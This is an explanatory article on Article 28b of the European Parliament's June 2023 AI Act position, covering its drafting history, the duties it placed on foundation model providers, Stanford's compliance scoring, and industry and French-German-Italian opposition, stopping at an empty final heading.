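# Article 28b: the European Parliament's 2023 obligations for foundation models in the AI Act

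## How foundation models entered the draft AI Act, April 2021 to June 2023

The European Parliament added Article 28b, a provision on foundation models, to the draft of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). Parliament adopted it on 14 June 2023 as part of its position for negotiations with the EU's national governments. It placed the same obligations on every company that develops a foundation model, whatever the model's size. It never took effect, because six months later the negotiators replaced it with rules that put more obligations on the most powerful models.

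A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on very broad data and that its developer or other companies can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University proposed the term in 2021, and the language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, quotes Parliament's definition, which covers a model "trained on broad data at scale" that developers design for "generality of output" and can adapt to many different tasks.

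The AI Act calls a company a "provider" if it develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds an AI system on another company's model. If a software firm pays for access to an OpenAI model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, OpenAI is the provider of the model and the software firm is the downstream provider. Much of the drafting between 2021 and 2023 was about how to divide duties between these two kinds of provider.

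Three institutions make EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, and the directly elected Parliament each amend it, and both must approve the same text. National governments take turns holding the Council presidency for six months, and the presidency writes the compromise drafts. Parliament's committees appoint members (MEPs) as rapporteurs to lead the drafting, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with them. Once the Council and Parliament each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to work out a common text.

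### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The proposal was modelled on EU product-safety law, which focuses on the manufacturer and what a product is for. It banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and required some transparency in certain lower-risk cases. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the agreement that ended the negotiations, the Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk.

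A model that can draft emails, sort CVs and summarise medical notes has no single intended use, so it fell into none of these categories until a company built a product with it. That company then became the provider of a high-risk system and had to meet the requirements. The model's developer was expected to do little beyond cooperate, and even that expectation appeared only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that help courts interpret it but create no obligations. Under this recital, suppliers of "pre-trained models and data", like suppliers of software tools and network services, "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and authorities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces this approach to the kind of AI the Commission had in mind, mostly narrow models trained for one task such as classifying images. The Commission assumed that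 a company building a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

Under the Commission's wording of Article 28, a company that changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system became its provider, and the original provider lost that status and the duties attached to it.

A group of researchers whose leaders included Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute later argued that the draft "effectively exempted" the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements. That seems a fair description of the 2021 text. In Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the group called for rules covering the whole life of a general-purpose model, and 57 institutions and individuals signed in support.

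### The Council's position, November 2021 to December 2022

The Council addressed the problem under a different name, "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that perform widely useful functions such as recognising speech, translating or answering questions. Slovenia, which held the presidency in the second half of 2021, proposed excluding them from the Act. Its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), explained that other companies may integrate general-purpose technology into their own systems, which may leave its provider with little or no influence over whether those systems comply. Whoever specified a purpose for the technology and marketed it for that purpose would therefore count as the provider. Under the recital accompanying the new Article 52a, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal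 to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), putting a general-purpose system on the market "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act, whether the system was open source or not.

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Its compromise text of May 2022 deleted the Slovenian article and added Articles 4a to 4c, which brought in general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the high-risk obligations, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The definition still depended on the provider's intentions, covering systems "intended by the provider" to perform generally applicable functions (Council of the EU, 2022).

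The Czech presidency then produced several more drafts, and on 18 November 2022 the member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously to send the last one to ministers. The ministers also voted unanimously on 6 December to adopt it as the Council's "general approach", or negotiating position, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

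The general approach, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept the French structure but postponed most of the substance. Article 4b applied the requirements for high-risk systems to any general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. They would take effect only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule made under the member states' supervision, specifying how each requirement should work for general-purpose systems. The Commission had to adopt it within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Since the requirements referred throughout to a system's intended purpose, which general-purpose systems lack, Article 4b substituted possible high-risk use. Providers would check their own compliance, keep technical documentation for ten years and give downstream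 providers the information they needed.

The Council's covering note presented the implementing act as a way for governments to "keep the final say". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* instead says that leaving the details for later avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging, though both explanations may well be true.

Article 4c exempted a provider from Article 4b if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information that came with the system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that somebody might misuse the system. A provider who learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies. That depends on how strictly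 the authorities would have read the good-faith condition. A lenient regulator would have accepted a line in the terms of use, but a strict one could have refused the exemption in almost every case, because a developer with thousands of customers nearly always has some reason to suspect that one of them will misuse the product.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after the ambassadors had settled the Council's position on general-purpose AI and less than a week before the ministers voted on it. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023 and made general-purpose AI a political priority.

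### Drafting in Parliament

Parliament was slower, which left it time to react. Its rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for the internal market committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. Their draft report dated from April 2022, and in February 2023 they still had no plan for special rules on chatbots. Tudorache told Reuters that month that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, was "not going to be covered" in depth. Coulter and Mukherjee report this remark in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, and also found that the Commission's 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" only once.

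A month later, on 14 March, the rapporteurs presented their own definition, which was based on how a system was trained. Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reported that critics thought the Council's definition was too vague and its obligations put too much legal liability on open-source projects. On 13 April, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the law would certainly cover models such as ChatGPT, but that it was not yet clear how.

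A leaked draft of 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, separated "foundational models" from other general-purpose AI and gave them their own article, 28b. Providers had to comply before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product, released it as open source or offered it as a service. The obligations no longer depended on high-risk use, and providers could not opt out.

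The draft's recitals justified this by citing the models' complexity, the downstream company's "lack of control" over their development, and the "consequent power imbalance" between that company and the models' maker. Slovenia had argued that the maker of a general-purpose system could not control what its customers did with it. The MEPs replied, in effect, that customers could not control how the maker had built it. Both points are correct, and each supports placing a duty on the company with the relevant knowledge, which is a reason to regulate both.

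The same draft defined a "large training run" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no number for the threshold. A new EU body, the AI Office, would issue guidelines on the threshold and keep a record of known runs. Providers that crossed the threshold had no additional duties under Article 28b.

Agreement came quickly after that. On 17 April, a dozen MEPs working on the Act signed an open letter that accepted some of the concerns about existential risk from AI raised in an earlier letter from an organisation backed by Elon Musk. The signatories called on AI laboratories to "substantially increase efforts" to make their models safe (Tudorache, Benifei and Voss, 2023). Coulter and Mukherjee, citing four people who attended the meetings, report that on the same day the two rapporteurs proposed requiring companies to disclose copyrighted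 training material. The previous Friday's draft already contained a short version of that duty. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted companies to get permission from the copyright owners first, but colleagues rejected this as too restrictive.

A meeting on 19 April meant to seal the political deal became a technical discussion of general-purpose AI, and the committees postponed the vote planned for 26 April, as Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported. The groups reached a deal on 27 April, ten days after the copyright proposal.

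### Changes between the April draft and the adopted article

The largest change was the removal of paragraph 6 of the April draft, which required "know your business customer" checks similar to those in banking. Before a downstream provider could use a model, the model's provider would have had to collect the downstream provider's contact details, a copy of an identity document, any trade-register number and a signed commitment to use the model lawfully. Throughout the model's lifetime, it would also have had to take random samples to find out how customers intended to use the model and how they actually used it. It would have had to watch for public incidents and notify the national authority without undue delay if it identified a serious incident or a breach of EU law. The adopted Article 28b contains none of these requirements. Its duties concern a model's development and documentation,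 and the provider has no general duty to monitor how customers use the model after release.

Outside scrutiny also became weaker. The April text required providers to involve independent experts in identifying and reducing risks and in evaluating the model. The June text required "appropriate methods such as" the involvement of independent experts. A provider could therefore argue that testing by its own staff was appropriate, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why.

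A third change affected customers who use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The April draft required the provider to help these customers for as long as the service ran, unless it gave them the model with extensive information about its data and development, or restricted the service so that they could comply without further help. Parliament moved this provision to recital 60f, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Article 28 kept a narrower duty, requiring a foundation model's provider to supply documentation, technical access or other assistance when the model was "directly integrated" in a high-risk system.

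Parliament also added requirements that providers use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste, once those standards existed, and design models so that their consumption could be measured and logged. It made two duties for generative AI more precise. Safeguards against illegal content would have to respect freedom of expression, and instead of disclosing copyrighted training data, providers would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its use.

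Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* called the language on fundamental rights and free expression the only significant late change to the rules on foundation models, and listed environmental standards for the models as part of the deal. Svenja Hahn, a liberal MEP, told Reuters that the compromise was "innovation-friendly" because it set requirements for transparency and quality without classifying the models as high-risk. Neither Euractiv nor Coulter and Mukherjee explain why the customer checks and the incident duty disappeared. The customer checks may have been dropped because the April text covered open-source models, and a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot collect identity documents from every company that uses it, or sample how those companies use it. This is a guess, and it does not explain the loss of the incident duty, which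 an open-source developer could have met whenever it learned of an incident.

Inside Privacy's account of the text that the committees approved on 11 May already includes the June version's energy duty, summary of copyrighted data and paragraph numbers. MEPs therefore seem to have given the article its final shape in the four weeks after the leaked draft. Some of that work came after the political deal, since Digital Watch's *EU Parliament finalises text of AI Act ahead of key committee vote* (2023) reported last-minute changes to the wider text in the days before the committees met.

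### The votes of May and June 2023

The two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Wodecki's *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models* (2023). The full Parliament followed on 14 June with 499 votes for, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). These majorities are weak evidence of support for Article 28b in particular, because MEPs were voting on amendments to the entire Act, and the political groups had agreed in April not to table alternatives, with a partial exception for biometric surveillance.

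The minutes of the sitting, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), show that directly after the plenary vote Tudorache asked for the file to go back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions, and that Parliament agreed. Article 28b was therefore a negotiating position and never became law. Its counterpart in the trilogues was Article 4b, proposed by the Council of the EU, which covered general-purpose systems only where they might end up in high-risk uses. Comparing the two articles for its members, the Council described them as different ways to distribute responsibilities more fairly between the companies that make AI systems and those that build on them.

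## What Article 28b required of every provider

Article 28b was amendment 399 of the 771 that the European Parliament (2023) adopted on 14 June. Its first paragraph set the scope, the second listed seven duties, the third dealt with record keeping and the fourth added three duties for generative AI. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 23 January 2024, after the negotiators had agreed on different rules. In March 2024 the European Parliament (2024) formally replaced the amendments with a new position.

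### Which models it covered

Paragraph 1 kept the April draft's rule that providers had to comply before releasing a model, however they distributed it. Who had to comply therefore depended on the definition of a foundation model in Article 3(1c).

Parliament set no minimum for a model's parameters, training compute, users or revenue, so a start-up with ten employees would have had the same list of duties as Google. The definition referred to size only in the phrase "at scale", which Parliament did not quantify.

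Recital 60g excluded from the definition pre-trained models that were developed for a "more limited set of applications" and could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its stated reason was that such models are easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. That is debatable, because a neural network that only reads X-rays can be as opaque as a chatbot. Some models would also have been hard to classify, such as one that translates between a hundred languages, which needs very broad data but does only one kind of work.

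Parliament separately defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that can be used in many applications for which it was not specifically designed. Such a system may be built on a foundation model, and many systems can use the same model. Because Article 28b applied to the model, OpenAI would have owed these duties once for GPT-4, not again for each product its customers built with it.

Article 28b also covered open-source foundation models. Article 2(5e) exempted AI components under free and open-source licences unless they formed part of a high-risk system or certain other regulated systems, but its last sentence excluded foundation models from that exemption. A group of volunteers who published a language model would therefore have had all the duties in Article 28b, even though a volunteer who published a small image-processing library would usually have been exempt.

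Under Article 2(5d), the Act did not apply to research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A university could therefore have trained a foundation model and studied it in the laboratory without complying with Article 28b. But several duties concerned choices made during training, so a university that later decided to release its model would have needed records from the start of the project.

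### The seven duties in paragraph 2

The first duty, in point (a), was to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law. The provider would have had to work out what harm the model could do, test for it, change the model or its training to reduce it, and keep evidence of these steps. This work had to begin before development and continue throughout it. The provider also had to document any risks it could not remove.

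Parliament set no level of remaining risk above which a provider had to withhold a model. An authority might have argued that a very dangerous model failed the requirement in point (c) for an appropriate level of safety, but point (a) by itself required providers only to mitigate risks and honestly list those that remained. It was also unclear how far a provider had to go in anticipating harms. The maker of a hiring tool can work out the likely harms from its purpose, but the maker of a language model has to consider almost anything people do with text.

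Point (b) allowed providers to train only on datasets covered by "appropriate data governance measures", which included checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for possible biases and correcting for them. Developers train language models on text from so many websites that no team can read all of it. Automated filters and checks on samples would presumably have been enough, though the article did not specify this.

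Point (c) required the provider to design the model for appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its lifecycle. Suitable ways to assess these levels included model evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces a given output. In 2023 nobody could explain in any detail how a large language model reached its answers, so providers could have complied only if a modest level of interpretability counted as "appropriate".

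"Corrigibility" is an unusual word in a product law. In AI safety research, a corrigible system is one that does not resist when its operators correct it or shut it down. Neither the article nor the recitals on foundation models explained the term, so a lawyer might have read it as requiring only that the provider be able to fix faults, which is much easier to satisfy.

Point (d) contained the energy requirements that Parliament had added after April, and it was the only duty with a delayed start. The delay applied to the use of standards for saving energy and resources. Providers also had to make a model's consumption measurable, along with its other environmental effects where technically feasible. This requirement came after the sentence granting the delay, so it is most naturally read as applying from the beginning.

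Point (e) required the provider to write extensive technical documentation and "intelligible instructions for use" for downstream providers. A company building a high-risk system could not meet its own obligations under the Act without knowing how the developer had trained the underlying model and where it failed. A related provision in Article 28 required measures to keep trade secrets confidential when a model's developer handed over information for a high-risk system.

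Point (f) required providers to set up a quality management system, meaning written procedures and assigned responsibilities, to ensure and document compliance. It gave them "the possibility to experiment" in how they did this, which is unusual in a legal requirement. Parliament probably added this freedom because there was no settled practice to copy.

Finally, point (g) required the provider to register the model in an EU database. Annex VIII, Section C, listed what the entry had to contain and required the provider to keep it up to date. Besides contact details and the model's name, the provider had to describe:

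- the data sources used in development;
- the model's capabilities and limitations, its foreseeable risks, the measures taken against them, and why any remaining risks could not be mitigated;
- the training resources, including computing power and training time;
- performance on public or industry benchmarks;
- the results of internal and external testing;
- the member states where the model was available.

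Recital 69 called for a database that anyone could search for free. Registration would therefore have made public much of what the other duties required a company to find out, including the risks it had failed to remove. In *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) compared the June 2023 text with the final law and found that Parliament's text put much more weight on public disclosure.

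### Records and generative AI

Paragraph 3 required providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. That was a long time by the industry's standards, since ChatGPT was less than seven months old when Parliament voted.

Paragraph 4 applied to providers of foundation models used in systems "specifically intended to generate" content such as complex text, images, audio or video. It also applied to companies that specialised someone else's foundation model into such a system, so it was the only part of the article that applied directly to some downstream providers.

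The first of its three duties was to comply with Article 52(1), under which people had to be told, in a clear and timely way, that they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. Where relevant, they also had to be told which functions used AI, whether a human oversaw the system, who was responsible for its decisions and how to object to them. The European Parliament's official summary describes this duty more broadly, as "disclosing that the content was AI-generated", and recital 60g contains similar language, but the binding cross-reference was narrower. A chatbot that told users it was a chatbot would have satisfied Article 52(1) even if they then published its essays without a label. Article 52(3) covered the labelling of deepfakes and placed that duty on the users of the systems that made them.

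The second duty required a provider to train the model, and where applicable design and develop it, with "adequate safeguards" against output that broke EU law, in line with the state of the art. In practice this would have meant measures such as filtering the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. A single illegal output would not necessarily have been a breach, since the safeguards only had to be adequate.

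The third requirement was to publish a summary of copyrighted training data. A company that had trained on a large part of the web could not easily have separated the protected material from the rest, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, and there is no complete register of protected works. Parliament did not specify how much detail was sufficient, so a company might have tried listing its main sources and stating that most of their content was protected.

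### Standards and self-assessment

Only the duty to reduce energy use was formally delayed until standards existed, but most of the other duties depended on standards in practice. Points (a), (b) and (c) use the word "appropriate", and a provider would have wanted to know what it meant before spending money on compliance. The closing sentence of paragraph 2 required providers to take account of the state of the art, including as reflected in harmonised standards. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and companies can follow them to show that they comply with a law.

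No such standards for Article 28b existed in June 2023. Recital 61a called on the Commission to make its first requests for them within two months of the law's entry into force, and the Commission could write its own specifications if the standards were missing or inadequate. Parliament also wanted guidelines from the Commission on applying the article, and benchmarking guidance from the AI Office and national measurement bodies. If the standards, specifications and guidance had all come late, providers would have had binding duties but little guidance on how much testing was enough.

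Providers would have judged their own compliance. Recital 60g stated that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". Article 28b did not require providers to complete a formal conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity or attach the CE mark, as makers of high-risk systems had to.

Parliament's reason, given in recital 60h, was that expertise in conformity assessment for foundation models was lacking and methods for third-party audits were "still under development". Developers were meanwhile working out their own methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Parliament accepted that these could do part of the job of an audit. This view was realistic in 2023, when few organisations outside the large laboratories could have tested a model like GPT-4 thoroughly. But unless a provider chose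 to bring in outsiders, the first independent check would have come only when an authority asked for the documents.

### Computing power and large training runs

The obligations applied regardless of how much compute a provider used to train its model, but the registration annex required every provider to disclose the computing power and training time involved. For high-risk systems, however, Parliament deleted the Commission's requirement to document the computational resources used to develop, train and test them.

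The adopted text also kept the April draft's term "large training runs", in Article 3(1e), and still set no numerical threshold for it. Under Article 56b, the AI Office would still issue guidelines on the threshold and record "known instances" of such runs. Its other tasks included reporting annually on the development, proliferation and use of foundation models, with policy options for addressing their risks, and meeting regularly with providers about their compliance with Article 28b.

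This arrangement was weak because it covered only "known" training runs, and Article 28b did not require a company to notify anyone when it started or finished a large one. The AI Office would have seen the compute figures when the company registered the model, shortly before release. If a company trained a very powerful model and did not release it, the Office would have had to find out some other way.

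### Enforcement and fines

National supervisory authorities, one in each member state, would have enforced the article, with the AI Office coordinating and advising them. Under Article 71(4), a foundation model provider that breached its obligations could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. This was half the maximum the Commission had proposed in 2021 for the general category of breaches. Parliament set higher maximums for using a banned AI practice (€40 million or 7 percent) and for breaking the rules on data and transparency for high-risk systems (€20 million or 4 percent).

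The 2 percent limit exceeded €10 million only for companies with turnover above €500 million. Below that, every company faced the same €10 million ceiling, which for a small developer could have been more than its annual revenue. But authorities had to consider a company's size and turnover when setting a fine, along with factors such as intent and cooperation, and they could issue an order or a warning instead. Parliament also prohibited contracts that shifted the penalties to someone else, such as a model provider's customers.

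### Stanford's assessment of June 2023

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), a first estimate of how far existing companies were from complying. They extracted 22 requirements for foundation model providers from Parliament's text and kept the 12 they could assess from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They then scored ten providers, each represented by its flagship model, from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points.

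Parliament had not explained how to measure compliance, so the researchers wrote their own scoring rules. For data sources, the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* gave a provider one point for even a vague description such as "Internet data", and one more each for describing the stages of training, giving the sizes of the different sources and naming specific ones. Two of the researchers scored every provider independently and agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The whole team then settled the final scores in discussion.

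BLOOM, an open-source model from the company Hugging Face and the research project BigScience, came first with 36 points. The Decoder put GPT-NeoX, an open-source model from the research group EleutherAI, second with 29. Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023) reported scores of 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic and the German company Aleph Alpha scored lowest, with 7 and 5 points, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

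Most providers did badly on copyrighted training data, energy and computing resources, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Techzine's *Research* reported that GPT-4, for example, lost points on copyright and on the computing power and energy used in training, while LLaMA's gaps included its testing methods and the member states where it was available. Many companies listed their models' risks, but few disclosed what they had done about them or whether it had worked. None of the ten providers explained why they could not mitigate the remaining risks, an explanation the registration annex would have required.

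Scores depended heavily on how a developer released its model. EleutherAI's openly released model got 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources, while PaLM 2, which Google kept under its own control, got 11 of the 12 for deployment. This is roughly what one would expect, since a company that sells access to a model has commercial reasons to keep its training data secret, and a developer that lets anyone download a model can't easily know where people use it.

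Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was nevertheless feasible. Their main evidence was that taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42 out of 48. Between them, the two companies were already doing most of what the 12 requirements asked. This is weaker evidence that one company could do all of it at once, because the two companies' strengths came partly from opposite decisions about release. The researchers thought most of the remaining work was small compared with the effort of building a model, and they expected fines to change companies' behaviour.

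The law firm Fieldfisher was more pessimistic about the May draft. It thought that if the draft had already been in effect, it would probably have forced models such as GPT-3 and PaLM 2 off the market immediately. The two assessments are compatible, because Stanford also found that no provider fully complied, and paragraph 1 barred non-compliant models from the market. But Stanford was asking what companies could achieve with some time to prepare, and it expected the Act to take effect only in 2025 or 2026, according to the project's public repository, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*.

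The scores measured what companies had published rather than whether they would have complied with the law. A provider that tested its model carefully but kept the results private could have scored 0 for testing, though it could have shown them to a regulator. Anthropic's 7 points are therefore weak evidence of how safe its model was. But the researchers acknowledged that their scores underestimated how hard full compliance would be, because they had left out some of the most substantive requirements, which outsiders could not assess. Their case for feasibility is persuasive for the disclosure duties, but much less so for duties such as making a model interpretable or corrigible.

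The team also wanted one addition to Parliament's text, a requirement that providers disclose how people use foundation models, for instance to get medical advice or draft legal documents. It suggested applying this only to the most influential providers, just as the EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on very large online platforms.

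## Objections from industry and three governments, and the December 2023 agreement

### What the companies asked for

OpenAI began lobbying EU officials about the AI Act well before Parliament drafted Article 28b. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page paper that the company sent to the Commission and the Council in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. It also wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.

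Parliament left that amendment out and gave foundation models a separate category with fewer duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The paper is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weak evidence that it changed the text, because OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, and Parliament made the change. MEPs also had their own objections. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Axel Voss complained in March 2023 that a similar proposal would classify many harmless activities as high-risk.

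On 30 June, two weeks after the plenary vote, more than 150 executives published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that foundation models would be "heavily regulated" whatever their use, and predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and that a "critical productivity gap" would open between Europe and the United States. Fortune listed Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens among the signatories. One of the letter's three initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founding adviser to Mistral AI, a French start-up then a few months old.

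The large American companies concentrated on changing the wording. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states during the trilogues. Microsoft wanted the negotiators to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company did not place on the market. Article 28b also covered models that a company put into service without selling them, so this change would probably have exempted companies that used a powerful model only internally. Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed the requirement to provide a summary of copyrighted training data, which Microsoft called "disproportionate and burdensome". Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its wording next to that of the three institutions.

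### Open-source developers and small providers

Open-source developers were more specific about which duties they could not meet. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a paper by the research group EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations, estimated that several hundred openly available models fitted Parliament's definition. The organisations thought the quality management system would be the biggest obstacle, because it required a finished product to set standards for and staff who knew both the law and the technology. Volunteer projects also train their models on other people's computers, and only the owners of those computers can measure energy use accurately. EleutherAI added on its blog that cloud companies treated some of this information as proprietary.

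The duty to keep documents for ten years was a problem for informal groups of volunteers, because it was unclear who would be responsible for the files. EleutherAI had been such a group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity. The organisations also feared that they would have to hire independent auditors, but this objection was weaker, since the adopted text no longer strictly required outside experts.

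They proposed that the duties on risk assessment, data governance, documentation and generative AI should apply to every provider. The other duties, including registration, would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that crossed a threshold set by the AI Office. Registration was an odd choice for the second group, because open developers already published much of the information the database would have required.

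*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, made a similar case for commercial start-ups. It argued that imposing full duties on every provider would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had a considerable lead. It proposed reserving the full duties for "systemically important" models, whose developers could better afford them and whose failures would harm more people. Smaller providers would still identify risks, test their models and document them, but less rigorously.

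The point about cost is sound, because a quality management system costs a company with ten customers nearly as much as one with ten million. The point about harm is less convincing. A biased model does less damage if few people use it, but a single malicious user can do harm with a model that can help with a cyberattack. Legislators who wanted to spare small providers therefore needed a criterion other than company size for identifying dangerous models.

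### The Spanish proposals

Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023. On 17 October it circulated possible compromises for a trilogue a week later, Euractiv reported. Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and two other companies described the plan in a joint statement with an industry group, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). It had three tiers:

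- Providers of all foundation models would document the model, its training and the results of their own tests.
- Providers of "very capable" models, which the presidency wanted to identify by training compute, would also have to let vetted outsiders test them.
- General-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or private users would have additional obligations.

In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft urged governments to regulate only "the most capable category of models". The plan to regulate models in tiers became public four days later, and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft must have had inside information. That is plausible, although Bruegel and the open-source developers had already proposed tiers in public.

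Google wanted the negotiators to reject the plan. It argued in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that more compute predicts a more capable model only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. Two models trained with equal compute could differ greatly in safety if only one developer had tested its model carefully. Google preferred to judge models by their performance in tests, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of assessing how manufacturers build them.

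The technical criticism was largely right, since developers were already getting better results from smaller models. But Google admitted that suitable tests were not yet established, wanted voluntary codes to define them, and opposed a general requirement for outside testing. The comparison with crash tests supports a stricter system than Google proposed, because the EU requires them for new car models.

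The European AI Forum and its partners went further and claimed that training compute had no effect on a model's risk. This claim is hard to defend, and even Google acknowledged that larger models tended to be more capable. The Forum and its partners suggested distinguishing between open and closed models instead. A developer that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while the developer of a closed model would face outside testing before release and audits afterwards. This would have rewarded transparency, but letting anyone download a model with dangerous capabilities does not make it safer.

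At the trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules for foundation models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to all of them. It therefore conceded the main feature of Article 28b before the three governments objected in November.

Spain followed with a draft text on 5 November. It would require all providers to supply technical documentation and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" within 18 months of the Act taking effect, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. On 7 November, Spain proposed giving the Commission sole power to enforce some of the obligations, including the right to demand access to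 models, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

### The breakdown and the non-paper

At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. The next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as they left the room he would have put the chances of success at no more than 10 percent.

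To adopt the law, the Council needed the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of that population, and under the voting rules they needed only one more government to block the law.

The three governments set out their position on 18 November in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. They argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so the Act should regulate general-purpose systems and their uses. For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

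The mandatory part was a model card, a short document describing how a model works and what it can and cannot do. It might list the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check how developers used the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. The EU would impose no sanctions at first, but it could create penalties after a further impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the problem.

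France and Germany both had a domestic company to protect. France hoped Mistral would build a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had recently received funding commitments of $500 million. Both companies feared that strict rules would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Italy's reasons are less clear, as neither Taylor Wessing nor Corporate Europe Observatory names an Italian company behind the country's position.

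The competitive argument had been stronger in June, when Parliament proposed the same duties for start-ups as for OpenAI. Under the Spanish draft, the strictest duties would have fallen mainly on non-European companies, yet the three governments opposed that two-tier system too. The Decoder reported their concern that a code binding only the largest providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. Mistral and Aleph Alpha may also have expected to cross the threshold eventually, but this is speculation.

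### How much influence Mistral and Aleph Alpha had

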